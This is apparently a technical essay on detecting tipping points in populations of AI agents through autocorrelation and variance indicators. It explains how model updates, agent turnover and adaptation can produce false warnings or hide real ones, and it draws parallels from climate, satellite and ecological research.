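change in x per unit of time = −λx + m(t) + noise, where m(t) = λμ(t) + dμ/dt

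The regression compares each change in x with the value of x just before it. The slope is −λ, and the intercept, m(t), depends on both the position and the movement of the equilibrium μ. If μ is constant, so is m(t), and a slope of −0.1 per day with an intercept of 1.0 would mean that λ is about 0.1 per day and μ is about 10. If μ changes linearly over time, so does m(t). For a seasonal system, m(t) is a sum of at least two pairs of sine and cosine waves based on a known period, so that the rise can be steeper than the fall.

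Because the method divides each change by the time it took, it can use irregular observations without interpolation. Over long gaps this ratio understates λ, because much of the recovery is complete well before the next observation. A formula based on the average interval corrects most of this error. The regression provides a standard error for λ that includes the uncertainty about the equilibrium. If the 95% confidence interval reaches zero, the data can't rule out that the system has become unstable.

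Smith and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with an annual cycle that moved slowly through a bifurcation over 75 years. The regression produced nearly the same λ values for this system as for a control run without the cycle, and it still worked when they deleted many observations at random or in long blocks. Three common ways of removing the cycle beforehand all substantially biased λ: STL, fitting waves, and subtracting the average for each calendar month. However, the test favored the regression because the simulated cycle was a smooth wave whose period they knew.

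In their analysis of a Greenland ice core, λ appeared to fall before many abrupt warmings, but the evidence was inconclusive once they corrected for uneven sampling. For a glacier that periodically surges, they added a curved term to m(t) to represent its acceleration, and λ still fell before the surge. They warn that without such a term, a fall in λ might only reflect the glacier moving away from its earlier average speed, rather than critical slowing down. An analyst therefore has to know roughly how the equilibrium moves. Choosing the number of terms in m(t) is also like choosing a bandwidth, because too few leave a trend in the data and too many absorb the fluctuations.

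The regression lets μ change within a window but still assumes that λ and σ are constant. For seasonal data, the window must cover at least one full cycle, and preferably several. Smith and colleagues used windows of three years for the glacier and 200 years for the ice core. Other methods, such as Kalman filtering, let λ drift but require an assumption about how fast it drifts. A model update may also move the equilibrium in a single step, which neither a straight line nor a smooth wave can represent.

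## Telling a model update from an approach to a tipping point

A model update can shift a population's average behaviour overnight without changing how it recovers from disturbances. Any rolling window that spans the shift then shows higher variance and AC1, just as it would if recovery were slowing, so analysts may mistake a harmless update for an approaching tipping point. An update can also move the tipping point itself. The population may then tip without its recovery slowing first, so analysts may miss the danger.

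### A step in the mean

Suppose that an update moves the average number of daily messages by δ, and that a share p of the window's observations come after it. The window's overall average lies between the two levels, pδ from the old one and (1 − p)δ from the new one. Averaging the squares of these distances, weighted by the shares, gives

(1 − p)(pδ)² + p((1 − p)δ)² = p(1 − p)δ²

The step adds this amount to the variance. It adds almost the same amount to the lag-1 covariance, the average product of neighbouring deviations from the mean, because only one pair of neighbours straddles the step. Write V for the variance of the fluctuations around either level and φ for their true AC1. Then

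variance = V + p(1 − p)δ²

AC1 = (φV + p(1 − p)δ²) / (V + p(1 − p)δ²)

With V = 1, φ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a step in the middle of the window adds 1 to both the variance and the lag-1 autocovariance. The variance becomes 2 and AC1 becomes 1.5/2 = 0.75. With daily data, an analyst would infer that the recovery time had grown from 1.4 to 3.5 days, although it had not changed. The table shows the effect as a 100-day window slides across the step, ignoring sampling error.

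| Days since the update | Variance | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 1.36 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For the first 50 days after the update, both indicators rise without interruption, so Kendall's τ would be 1. They then fall, and the false signal disappears once the last observation from before the update leaves the window. Frequent updates can keep the false signal from disappearing. If an update moves the mean every 70 days, a 100-day window always contains at least one step.

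Even if the fluctuations had no memory of their own (φ = 0), the same step would raise AC1 from 0 to 0.5. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) reports that the Box test, a standard test for autocorrelation, fails to control its false positive rate when the mean shifts.

Detrending removes most of a step but not all. If the analyst subtracts the average of the latest 10 days, the detrended data still jump at the update and drift back to normal over the next nine days. This leftover adds about 0.1 to the variance, compared with 1 without detrending, and stays in the window for the full 100 days.

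### Four effects of an update

An update can change the strength of the random disturbances (σ), the accuracy of the measurements or the recovery rate (λ), as well as the average. Measurements become less accurate if, for example, an analyst uses a language model to label hostile messages and a new version makes more random errors. If these errors are independent from one day to the next, they add to the variance but not to the lag-1 covariance, so AC1 falls.

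The next table starts from a variance of 1 and an AC1 of 0.5. It gives the indicators when half of the window falls after the update and when all of it does.

| What the update does | Mean | Variance (half past, then fully past) | AC1 (half past, then fully past) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the average by 2 | Steps to a new level | 2.0, then 1.0 | 0.75, then 0.50 |
| Doubles the noise, σ² | Unchanged | 1.5, then 2.0 | 0.50 throughout |
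| Adds measurement error with a variance of 1 | Unchanged | 1.5, then 2.0 | 0.33, then 0.25 |
| Halves the recovery rate, λ | Unchanged | 1.5, then 2.0 | 0.64, then 0.71 |

Only the last row describes slower recovery. Both indicators rise and stay high. Because they are calculated over a 100-day window, even a single drop in λ makes them rise gradually, so the gradual rise does not show that λ is still falling.

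One update can have several of these effects, and one effect can mask another. If λ halves and the update also adds measurement error with a variance of 0.83, AC1 ends at 0.50 and the variance at 2.83. The record would then look like one from a population with stronger noise and unchanged recovery.

### When satellites replace one another

These figures come from the linear recovery model, not from experiments on AI agents. The closest empirical parallel is in satellite records of vegetation, which often combine data from several instruments. *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series* (Smith, Zotta and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether changes of instrument could be mistaken for changes in an ecosystem's resilience.

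They simulated vegetation with a constant recovery rate and constant natural noise, then added measurement errors imitating those of the five satellites behind a microwave record from 1987 to 2017. The satellites' reliability scores ranged from 0.44 to 1. They averaged the satellites into one record, computed AC1 and variance in five-year windows, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times at each of several noise levels. Because the recovery rate and natural noise stayed constant, any systematic trend in AC1 or variance had to come from the instruments.

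When measurement errors were large, AC1 and variance moved in opposite directions, as in the third row of the table. With more accurate instruments, they mostly moved together in individual records, but their medians across all 1,000 records still moved in opposite directions. This is because chance variations differ between records and largely cancel in a median, whereas the change of instruments affects every record at the same time. Averaging the records before computing the indicators reduced the bias, as long as the measurement errors were not too large.

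In the real microwave record, the global medians of AC1 and variance moved in opposite directions and roughly followed the simulated curves. A second record, of how green the land is, matched its simulation less well. At most individual locations, however, the two indicators rose and fell together. Smith and colleagues conclude that estimates for single locations are reliable but that global or regional averages of the indicators need caution. They found no safe correction for the whole planet, because subtracting the global average from each location could also remove the signal of a real, widespread loss of resilience.

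The correlation between AC1 and variance, which they use as a check, can expose a change in measurement error when the two move in opposite directions, but it does not confirm a loss of stability when they move together. In the simulated vegetation without measurement error, the correlation was close to 1 although the recovery rate never changed, because chance fluctuations move both indicators in the same direction. A step in the mean also moves them together.

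The finding about averages probably also applies to AI agents. An operator might compute AC1 for each of 1,000 agent communities and average the results. If all the communities receive the same update, averaging would cancel the chance differences between them but not the update's effect.

### When an update moves the threshold

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) measured how many dissenting agents it takes to overturn a convention. In its game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter, Q or M. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its most recent rounds, usually five, but does not mention a wider group. Groups still settled on a single letter, which was M more often than Q for all four models tested.

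The experimenters then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. They counted how many committed agents it took for the whole group to switch.

| Model | Needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
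| Llama 2 70B | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The headline range of 2% to 67% overstates the difference between models, because 2% is for the weaker letter and 67% is for the stronger. The Llama 3 groups were also larger, had a memory of only three rounds and were run three times per condition instead of ten. But even among the three models with matching settings, the threshold for overturning M ranged from 21% to 67%.

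Changing the model could therefore push a population past its threshold at once. Eight committed agents would be too few to overturn Q in a group of 24 running on Llama 2. If the operator moved the other agents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the threshold would drop from 11 to 5, and the same eight would be more than enough. Nothing would have weakened gradually beforehand, so no rolling window could have shown the shift coming.

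Ashery and colleagues did not switch models during a run, but one of their tests resembles an update that preserves the agents' memories. They gave every Llama 3.1 agent a history in which all players had chosen Q. The group immediately switched to M, even though it had no committed agents. Llama 3 groups with the same kind of history stayed with Q.

The size of the fluctuations also did not reliably indicate how large a minority was needed to overturn a convention. Llama 3 groups stopped varying once they agreed on M, yet an eighth of the agents could overturn that convention. Llama 3.1 groups kept fluctuating slightly around M and withstood a much larger minority. A move from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 could therefore reduce the variance to zero while making the convention easier to overturn. AC1 would not help, because it is undefined for a record that never varies.

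Thresholds also depend on which agents interact. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using choice probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. If an update made some agents inflexible, its effect could depend more on their positions than on their number.

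### Tipping without slowing down

A system can also tip while its equilibrium is still strongly stable. In rate-induced tipping, as Pavithran and Sujith use the term, the equilibrium stays stable but moves too fast for the system to follow. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system so far from its equilibrium that it does not return, even if conditions stay constant.

In the linear recovery model, a sudden update can cause rate-induced tipping. If the equilibrium moves at a constant speed v, the system follows at a distance of v/λ. With λ = 0.5 per day and the rim of the valley 4 units from the bottom, the system tips if the equilibrium keeps moving faster than 2 units a day. An update that moves the equilibrium by 5 units at once leaves the population outside the new valley. The same change spread evenly over ten days would leave it at most 1 unit behind. In both cases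 λ and σ are constant, so the fluctuations give no warning. The distance from the equilibrium grows, but an analyst with only the record does not know where the new equilibrium is.

An update can make noise-induced tipping much more likely without affecting AC1. If fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 1 in 30,000 observations will lie more than 4 units out on the dangerous side. Doubling σ² raises that to about 1 in 430.

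The indicators can even make the system look safer if the valley narrows and steepens, as Titus and Gelbaum showed in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019). In the same example, if an update doubled λ and moved the rim from 4 units to 2, the chance would also rise to about 1 in 430, but the variance would halve and AC1 would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

Chance tipping is hard to study from past collapses. Boettiger and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age that found no slowing beforehand and attributed them to chance, although a later study disagreed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows how such events can still produce apparent warnings. Before tipping by chance, a system makes an unusually long excursion from equilibrium. If the excursion fills much of the measurement window, it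 raises variance and autocorrelation, so a researcher who selects only records that ended in collapse will find too many apparent warnings.

A calm period after an update does not prove the system is safe either, because a system can take time to leave a state that has become unstable. In the heated duct that Pavithran and Sujith studied, loud oscillations began at about 600 watts when they raised the power in small steps and let the system settle. When they raised the voltage by 120 millivolts a second, the oscillations began at a power about 470 watts higher. At the fastest rates, the oscillations began only after the heating power had stopped rising.

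### Checks on the record

If the date of an update is known, the analyst can split the record there, subtract each side's own average and compute the indicators separately. In the worked example, if only the mean moved, both sides have a variance of 1 and an AC1 of 0.50. If λ halved, the later side has a variance of 2 and an AC1 of 0.71. Each side needs enough data, though. Detecting a halving of λ takes about 63 recovery times, and with 70 days between updates, that many fit only if the population recovers within about 1.1 days. If the update was unannounced, the analyst must also estimate its date.

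Some checks don't require the date of the update. Halving the window halves the time for which a step falsely raises AC1, whereas a lasting drop in λ keeps AC1 high whatever the window. Correlation at longer lags also helps. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021) shows that breaks in the mean keep the measured autocovariance above zero even at long lags. In a long window with the example's step in the middle, the correlation between observations ten days apart is about 0.5, compared with about 0.06 in a population whose AC1 is truly 0.75. A slow trend can also cause long-lag correlation, so such correlation is evidence of a changing mean but not specifically of an update.

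Gallagher, Lund and colleagues (2021), in *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints*, reduce the problem by analysing the change from each observation to the next. A step affects only one of these differences. For the linear recovery model, if r is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the differences, then

φ = 1 + 2r

The step in the 100-day example moves r only from −0.25 to −0.24, so the estimate of AC1 rises from 0.50 to 0.52 instead of to 0.75. However, this version is less precise. To match the precision of the usual estimate on a record without steps, it needs about 2/(1 − φ) times as much data, which is four times as much when AC1 is 0.50 and twenty times when it is 0.90. It also requires steps to be rare relative to the number of observations.

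The best check for a change in measurement is to run the old and new instruments on the same stored messages. If the old one is no longer available, the analyst can divide the lag-2 autocorrelation by the lag-1 autocorrelation. Independent errors reduce both by the same factor, so the ratio still equals the true φ once the analyst has accounted for steps in the mean. When variance and lag-1 autocorrelation move in opposite directions, that suggests a measurement change but doesn't rule out an approaching tipping point, because variance can fall near a bifurcation if outside noise weakens at the same time, as Le Penru and colleagues note.

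None of these checks can identify the cause when an update and an outside event happen on the same day. The analyst then needs a comparable group that did not receive the update. The checks also cannot locate the rim of the valley, because two populations with the same μ, λ and σ produce statistically identical records near equilibrium, even if one would tip after a disturbance half as large. If an update moves only the rim, passive observation cannot detect the change until a disturbance carries the population far from equilibrium. Detecting it earlier requires a deliberate test.

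## How agents entering and leaving change population statistics

Agents usually enter and leave a population a few at a time, so their turnover may not produce a sudden step in the record, as a model update that changes many agents on the same day can. Turnover can still make AC1 and variance rise for months, as if a tipping point were approaching, even though no individual agent's behavior has changed.

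### Adding up independent agents

Suppose that a monitored total, such as the number of messages a day, is the sum of many agents' contributions, and that the agents don't influence one another. Their fluctuations are then uncorrelated, so the total's variance is the sum of the agents' variances, and its lag-1 covariance is the sum of their lag-1 covariances. An agent with variance V and autocorrelation φ has a lag-1 covariance of φV. Dividing one sum by the other gives

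AC1 of the total = s₁φ₁ + s₂φ₂ + …

where s₁ is the share of the total's variance that comes from agents of type 1, and so on.

Suppose a population contains a fast-recovering type of agent with a lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) of 0.3 and a slow-recovering type with an AC1 of 0.9. If the slow type contributes 20% of the variance, the total has an AC1 of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. If its share grows to 60%, AC1 rises to 0.66. With daily data, an analyst would infer that the recovery time had doubled from 1.2 to 2.4 days, although no agent recovers more slowly than before.

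This takes fewer slow agents than the percentages suggest, because slow agents also fluctuate more. If the daily shocks have the same variance w for every agent, an agent's variance is w/(1 − φ²), which is 4.8 times as large for a slow agent as for a fast one. In a population of 1,000, 50 slow agents contribute 20% of the variance and 240 contribute 60%. Replacing 190 fast agents with slow ones also raises the total's variance by about 60%, so checking that both indicators rise together would not reveal that the mix of agents had changed.

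Doubling the number of independent agents without changing the mix of types doubles the variance of their total and halves the variance of their average, but leaves AC1 unchanged. The average over a shrinking population therefore becomes more variable even if each agent's variance stays the same.

### Variance within and between types

Some monitors measure how much agents differ from one another at one moment, instead of how a total fluctuates over time. This variance across agents has one part within types and another between them:

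variance across agents = Σ pₖvₖ + Σ pₖ(mₖ − m)²

Here pₖ is the share of agents in type k, vₖ is the variance within that type, mₖ is the type's average and m is the average of the whole population. For two types whose averages differ by δ, the between-type part is p(1 − p)δ², where p is the share of one type. This is the same expression as for a step in the mean. If δ = 4 and each type has an internal variance of 1, raising one type's share from 10% to 50% raises the variance across agents from 2.44 to 5, and raising the share further lowers the variance again.

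A steady average is equally weak evidence that the members have stayed the same. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) converted each Moltbook post into a vector representing its meaning, then averaged the vectors for each day. After the launch rush, the daily averages were nearly identical, but individual posts remained very different from one another, and words and phrases kept appearing and disappearing. Averaging tens of thousands of posts would give a steady result as long as the mix of contributors was stable, even if the agents themselves had been replaced.

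### Changes in shares and changes in behaviour

Demographers face a similar problem, because a country's death rate can rise simply because its population has aged. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) describes how Kitagawa, in 1955, separated the effect of different age structures from that of different death rates at each age. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies a symmetric version to jobs' exposure to AI. If w is a type's share and z its value, and a prime marks the later period, then

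change in average = Σ (w′ − w)(z + z′)/2 + Σ (z′ − z)(w + w′)/2

The first sum is the effect of changing shares, and the second is the effect of changes within types. The formula applies to the AC1 of a total, with variance shares as the weights. In the next table, the slow type's variance share rises from 20% to 60% as before, but the fast type's AC1 also rises, from 0.30 to 0.40.

| Type | Variance share | AC1 | Effect of shares | Effect within type |
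|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% → 40% | 0.30 → 0.40 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Slow | 20% → 60% | 0.90 → 0.90 | +0.36 | 0.00 |
| Total | 100% | 0.42 → 0.70 | +0.22 | +0.06 |

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the Kitagawa decomposition and the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolutionary change, both come from the rule for the change in a product. Frank's form of the Price equation multiplies the change in shares by the old values, and the change in values by the new shares. This form would divide the same rise of 0.28 into 0.24 and 0.04, so the split depends partly on convention.

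Variance shares can also change when no agents enter or leave. Suppose the population keeps its 950 fast and 50 slow agents, but the slow agents become less stable and their AC1 rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Their variance nearly doubles, which raises their share from 20% to 33%, and the total's AC1 rises from 0.42 to 0.51. The symmetric formula would attribute about 86% of that rise to changing shares, although it came entirely from the slow agents' loss of stability. An analyst can avoid this mistake by holding the number of agents of each type fixed, summing the variances and the lag-1 covariances across types, and then dividing the total covariance by the total variance.

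Changes in a population's composition can reverse the direction of a trend. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) grouped Reddit users by the year of their first post. Between 2010 and 2013, the average comment became about 10% shorter, but comments from every group already present in 2010 became 8% to 13% longer. The overall average fell because later users wrote shorter comments and greatly outnumbered the earlier ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) gives other examples from online behaviour and recommends analysing the subgroups separately when the paradox occurs.

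Data on AI agents can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked in each turn before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the larger and more varied population may partly explain the fall, but people may also have given the agent different work after the holidays.

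### Long memory that no agent has

In a first-order process, each value is φ times the previous value plus new noise, so the correlation between observations k steps apart is φᵏ. In a mixture of such processes, correlation decays more slowly than the AC1 suggests. When the slow type contributes 60% of the variance, the total has an AC1 of 0.66 and a ten-day correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.02 for a single process with the same AC1.

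*Aggregation and long memory* (Leipus, Philippe and colleagues, 2013) reviews a more extreme result that Clive Granger published in 1980. It concerns a very large population of independent agents whose φ values range continuously up to 1. If the density of agents near φ = 1 is proportional to (1 − φ)^β, with β between 0 and 1, the covariance of their sum falls only in proportion to k^(−β) at long lags k. With β = 0.5, quadrupling the lag only halves the covariance. Each agent's correlations die away exponentially, but the covariances of the sum add up to infinity over all lags, a property called long memory. If β is above 1, very slow agents are too rare to produce this effect.

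*On Long Memory Origins and Forecast Horizons* (2017) reports that later work generalized Granger's distribution of φ, so the result does not depend on his particular choice. A finite population's memory eventually decays at the rate of its slowest agent, but the population can resemble a long-memory process over a record of realistic length.

Correlation at long lags is a less reliable check for model updates when agents differ in speed, because an unchanging mixture of fast and slow agents can produce it, as can a shift in the mean. *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022) lists other possible causes, including dependence between the units of a large system. A mixture also has no single recovery time, so a window of "fifty recovery times" could be long enough for most agents but much too short for the slow ones that dominate the variance.

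### When unstable agents leave first

Random departures need not distort the indicators. In *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues, 2026), the random departure of one agent from a population of 100 lowers the expected variance across agents by only about 0.01%. But agents that fail, run out of money or annoy their operators may be more likely to leave, and the resulting survivor bias makes the remaining population look more stable.

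Suppose 200 of the 240 slow agents leave the earlier population, while all 760 fast agents stay. The total's AC1 falls from 0.66 to 0.42 and its variance halves, although no remaining agent has become more stable. The departures can also hide a real loss of stability. If the fast agents' AC1 rose from 0.3 to 0.5 over the same period, the total's AC1 would still fall, to 0.57.

On Reddit, the direction of the bias depends on what an analyst measures. Barbosa and colleagues found that average posting per active user rose with time since joining because less active users left sooner, not because individual users became more active. Those who stayed had posted more from the start. Users who wrote longer comments also tended to leave sooner, so departures pushed average comment length down.

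The same bias could affect one of Anthropic's findings. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this difference as trust growing gradually. Some of it could arise because people who were already comfortable with automatic approval were more likely to reach 750 sessions.

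### Repairs and the identity data they need

An analyst can reduce these distortions by separating groups, fixing their proportions or following the same agents over time.

| Indicator | Identity data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results by model version or entry cohort | The version behind each action, or each agent's arrival date | Selective departures within a group |
| Results reweighted to a fixed composition | Type labels and the number of agents of each type | Danger caused by the change in composition |
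| Panel of continuing agents | A lasting identity for each agent | Newcomers and agents that have left |

An entry cohort is a group of agents that arrived in the same period. Separating cohorts prevents newcomers from changing the figures for older agents, but each cohort still changes as its members leave. Barbosa and colleagues addressed this by also dividing cohorts by how long users eventually stayed. This method doesn't work for live monitoring, because nobody yet knows how long each agent will stay.

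Reweighting combines the current results for each type in fixed proportions. In the table of AC1 changes, AC1 rises from 0.42 to 0.50 with the original variance shares for both periods, and from 0.66 to 0.70 with the later shares. Fixed numbers of agents are safer weights than variance shares, for the reason given above. Reweighting fails when a new model version completely replaces an old one, because neither version has data from both periods.

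A panel avoids changes in membership and can make up for short records. If 100 independent agents have the same λ and each has a record ten recovery times long, their pooled records contain about as much information as one record of 1,000 recovery times. Pooling cuts the typical error in λ to about 4.5%, but it does not remove the upward bias from subtracting each agent's own average over such a short window. The panel also includes only survivors, so on a site like early Moltbook it would exclude most accounts.

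All these methods depend on records of who acted. Anthropic can link a user's requests across Claude Code sessions, but it cannot reliably group requests to its public API into sessions or directly measure how long API users have been active. In public data, several people may share one account, and posts with no recorded author can be mistaken for the work of a single agent. Price and colleagues found 16 Moltbook posts with no identifiable author and about 2 million upvotes in total, and they excluded these posts to avoid counting them as the work of one extraordinarily popular agent.

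### When composition is the danger

The mixture formula relies heavily on the agents being independent. If 1,000 agents have equal variances and the correlation between each pair is only 0.01, about 91% of the variance of their total comes from covariance between agents. The indicators then mostly reflect what the agents have in common, either because they influence each other or because outside events affect them all.

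Influence between agents can make a population unstable even when each agent would recover quickly on its own. Suppose that each day an agent keeps 0.3 of its own distance from equilibrium and adds b times the population's average distance, plus some private noise. The average distance is then multiplied by 0.3 + b each day, so at b = 0.7 it no longer returns to equilibrium. At b = 0.6, the AC1 of the average is 0.90, but in a population of 1,000 each agent's AC1 is only about 0.30 because private noise dominates its record. An analyst who calculated AC1 agent by agent would miss how close the population is to instability.

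Suppose that cautious agents have a b of 0.2 and imitative agents have a b of 0.9. The two types recover equally fast when tested alone, because they have nobody to copy. If imitators make up 20% of the population, the AC1 of the population average is 0.64. At 60% it is 0.92, and at about 71% the population becomes unstable. Here the change in composition causes the danger, so reweighting to the original 20% would remove a correct warning. In convention experiments by Ashery and colleagues, adding a few committed agents likewise made some groups switch conventions.

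Frank stresses that the decomposition only describes a change and that a causal reading requires further assumptions. One is that each type would have behaved the same way if the shares had been different. This assumption can fail when agents interact, even if they all follow the same rule. In the model that Monnoyer de Galland and colleagues analyse, random pairs of agents replace their values with the pair's average, while newcomers bring in fresh values. Their formulas imply that in a large population, the variance across agents settles at about a tenth of the variance among newcomers when there are nine interactions for each replacement, and at about a quarter when there are three. Because there is only one type, a decomposition by type would attribute this increase to behaviour, even though only the rate of turnover changed.

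*Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) reports experiments on a laboratory community of two interacting species. As heavier dilution brought the community closer to collapse, both populations fluctuated much more relative to their average densities, even though the producer's equilibrium density rose. The size of one species' fluctuations could therefore warn that the whole community is close to collapse. But the experiments and mathematics suggest that some other single-species indicators can fail when species interact.

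An analyst with records for each agent can check for coupling by dividing the variance of the total by the sum of the agents' individual variances. The ratio is about 1 if the agents are independent, whatever their types. In the example with b = 0.6, it is about 4.8. If AC1 rises while the ratio stays near 1, a change in the mix of independent agents is a plausible explanation. If the ratio also rises, reweighting could hide a real loss of stability.

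A high ratio doesn't prove that agents influence one another, because a shared schedule or outside event can also make them change together. Li and colleagues found that Moltbook agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, so mutual influence there may be weak. But a change to the instructions they all fetch from the site could raise the ratio even if the agents ignored one another. Disturbing a few agents and checking whether the rest respond would test influence more directly.

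## Warning signals in populations that adapt

Holding the mix of agents fixed removes the effect of turnover, but it does not help if the agents themselves change. Biologists have studied this problem in populations whose traits shift as conditions worsen. Some shifts are evolutionary, because individuals with better-suited traits leave more offspring, which inherit those traits. Others are plastic, meaning that an individual changes during its lifetime, as when a cell shrinks because food is scarce. Plasticity is the closer parallel to an agent that learns, but many biological models include both.

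### A model of abundance and traits

Baruah, Clements and colleagues (2018), in *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines*, follow a closed population in which survival and reproduction depend on a trait z. Conditions determine the trait's best value, θ. Two equations describe each generation:

N(t+1) = N(t) · R(t)

z̄(t+1) = a(t) + G · (selection gradient) + b · u(t)

N is abundance and R is the average growth factor. In the second equation, z̄ is the mean trait, a is its inherited part, and G is the genetic variance, the amount of inherited variation. The selection gradient measures how steeply fitness rises as the mean trait changes. The last term, the plastic response, depends on an environmental cue, u, and the strength of the reaction to it, b.

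Fitness falls along a bell curve of width ω as the trait moves away from θ. Without plasticity, selection closes a fixed share of the gap in each generation, G/(ω² + G). The gap also lowers the logarithm of the growth factor by

c = (θ − z̄)² / (2(ω² + G))

Suppose that crowding lowers log growth in proportion to abundance, so that ln R = r(1 − N/K) − c, where K is the abundance of a perfectly matched population. The equilibrium is K(1 − c/r). Each generation multiplies a small disturbance by 1 − (r − c). If random shocks to growth are the only disturbance, this factor is also the AC1 of abundance. As the gap widens, c rises and recovery slows, and the population collapses when c reaches r.

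The next table gives this AC1 for r = 0.5, ω² + G = 10 and an optimum that starts moving at 0.1 units per generation.

| Generations | No adaptation | Closes 5% of the gap per generation | Closes 10% of the gap per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 60 | Collapsed | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Adaptation weakens the signal because it removes part of the danger. In the last column, the equilibrium falls by 10% and AC1 rises by only 0.05, which would be very hard to detect. Adaptation can also delay a collapse without preventing it. If the optimum moves twice as fast, the population that closes 5% of the gap collapses after about 30 generations instead of 16.

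Adaptation also changes the threshold. Without it, the population collapses once the optimum has moved about 3.2 units. A population that closes 5% of the gap each generation can follow the optimum any distance, as long as the optimum moves less than about 0.16 units per generation. Collapse then depends on the speed of change, so a threshold estimated from a population that could not adapt would be wrong. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* also concludes that speed matters, because a fast change can cause a shift before conditions reach the tipping point.

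Whether AC1 responds at all depends on how crowding affects growth. In the model that Baruah and colleagues use, log growth falls with the logarithm of abundance. The multiplier is then 1 − ln R₀/ln K, where R₀ is the reproductive rate. The trait does not appear in it, so a growing mismatch would reduce the population without slowing its recovery. Baruah, Clements and Ozgul also found evidence of this sensitivity in *Eco-evolutionary processes underlying early warning signals of population declines*, where ecological and evolutionary factors significantly changed the strength of abundance-based signals in their models.

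Adaptation can also add slow fluctuations to abundance. A population that closes 5% of its gap to the optimum each generation takes about 20 generations to recover from a random shift in the optimum, and its abundance reflects that delay. Suppose the gap has settled at 2 units, where the multiplier for abundance is 0.70. If random shocks change abundance by about 10% per generation and move the optimum by about 0.1 units, the measured AC1 is about 0.90. An analyst would infer that abundance takes about nine generations to recover, when it actually takes less than three.

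### Evolutionary rescue

Evolutionary rescue occurs when genetic adaptation saves a population that would otherwise have died out. In the middle column of the table, an analyst raising an alarm at generation 30 would be right that recovery had slowed and that the population would soon collapse without adaptation. But the population does not collapse, so anyone who judges warnings only by outcomes would count this one as false. If the optimum then stopped moving, the gap would close and AC1 would return to 0.50.

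Rescue depends on whether the population survives long enough to adapt. Suppose a population of 1,000 with the same r and ω² + G faces a sudden jump in the optimum, and selection closes 5% of the gap per generation, whatever the size of the jump. After a jump of 4 units, the population falls to about 150 before it recovers. After a jump of 6 units, the equations give a minimum of less than half an individual, which means extinction.

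Plasticity can act sooner because it does not need a new generation. However, Ashander, Chevin and Baskett point out that high plasticity may increase the mismatch between a trait and its optimum when the environment varies randomly. An organism that has adjusted to current conditions can be poorly suited to the conditions that follow.

Monash Lens' *How do ecosystems collapse* (2024) reports that research led by Chris Blake and Mike McDonald gave the first experimental evidence that tipping points can evolve, and do so quickly. Monash University's *Evolution's role in ecosystem stability and tipping points* adds that evolution could cause an early collapse or aid recovery. Both accounts come from the researchers' own university. Evolution could do harm, for example, by favouring traits that benefit individuals at the expense of the group.

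### Warnings from traits

Traits may give an earlier warning than abundance if they respond to stress before numbers fall. Clements and Ozgul (2016) tested this in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, using 60 populations of *Didinium*, a single-celled predator. They reduced the prey supply at a fast, medium or slow rate, or not at all, with 15 populations in each group. A combined index that included body size predicted collapse more accurately than abundance alone. A common way to build such an index is to add up how many standard deviations each indicator has moved from its own earlier average.

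Behaviour may change earlier still. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) gradually added a pollutant to populations of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism. Behaviour changed first, then body form, then abundance, as earlier theory had predicted. Traits can also help to predict recovery. In *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019) used a model and fisheries data, and found that trait and abundance signals each appeared before overfished stocks recovered. Combining the two gave the best predictions.

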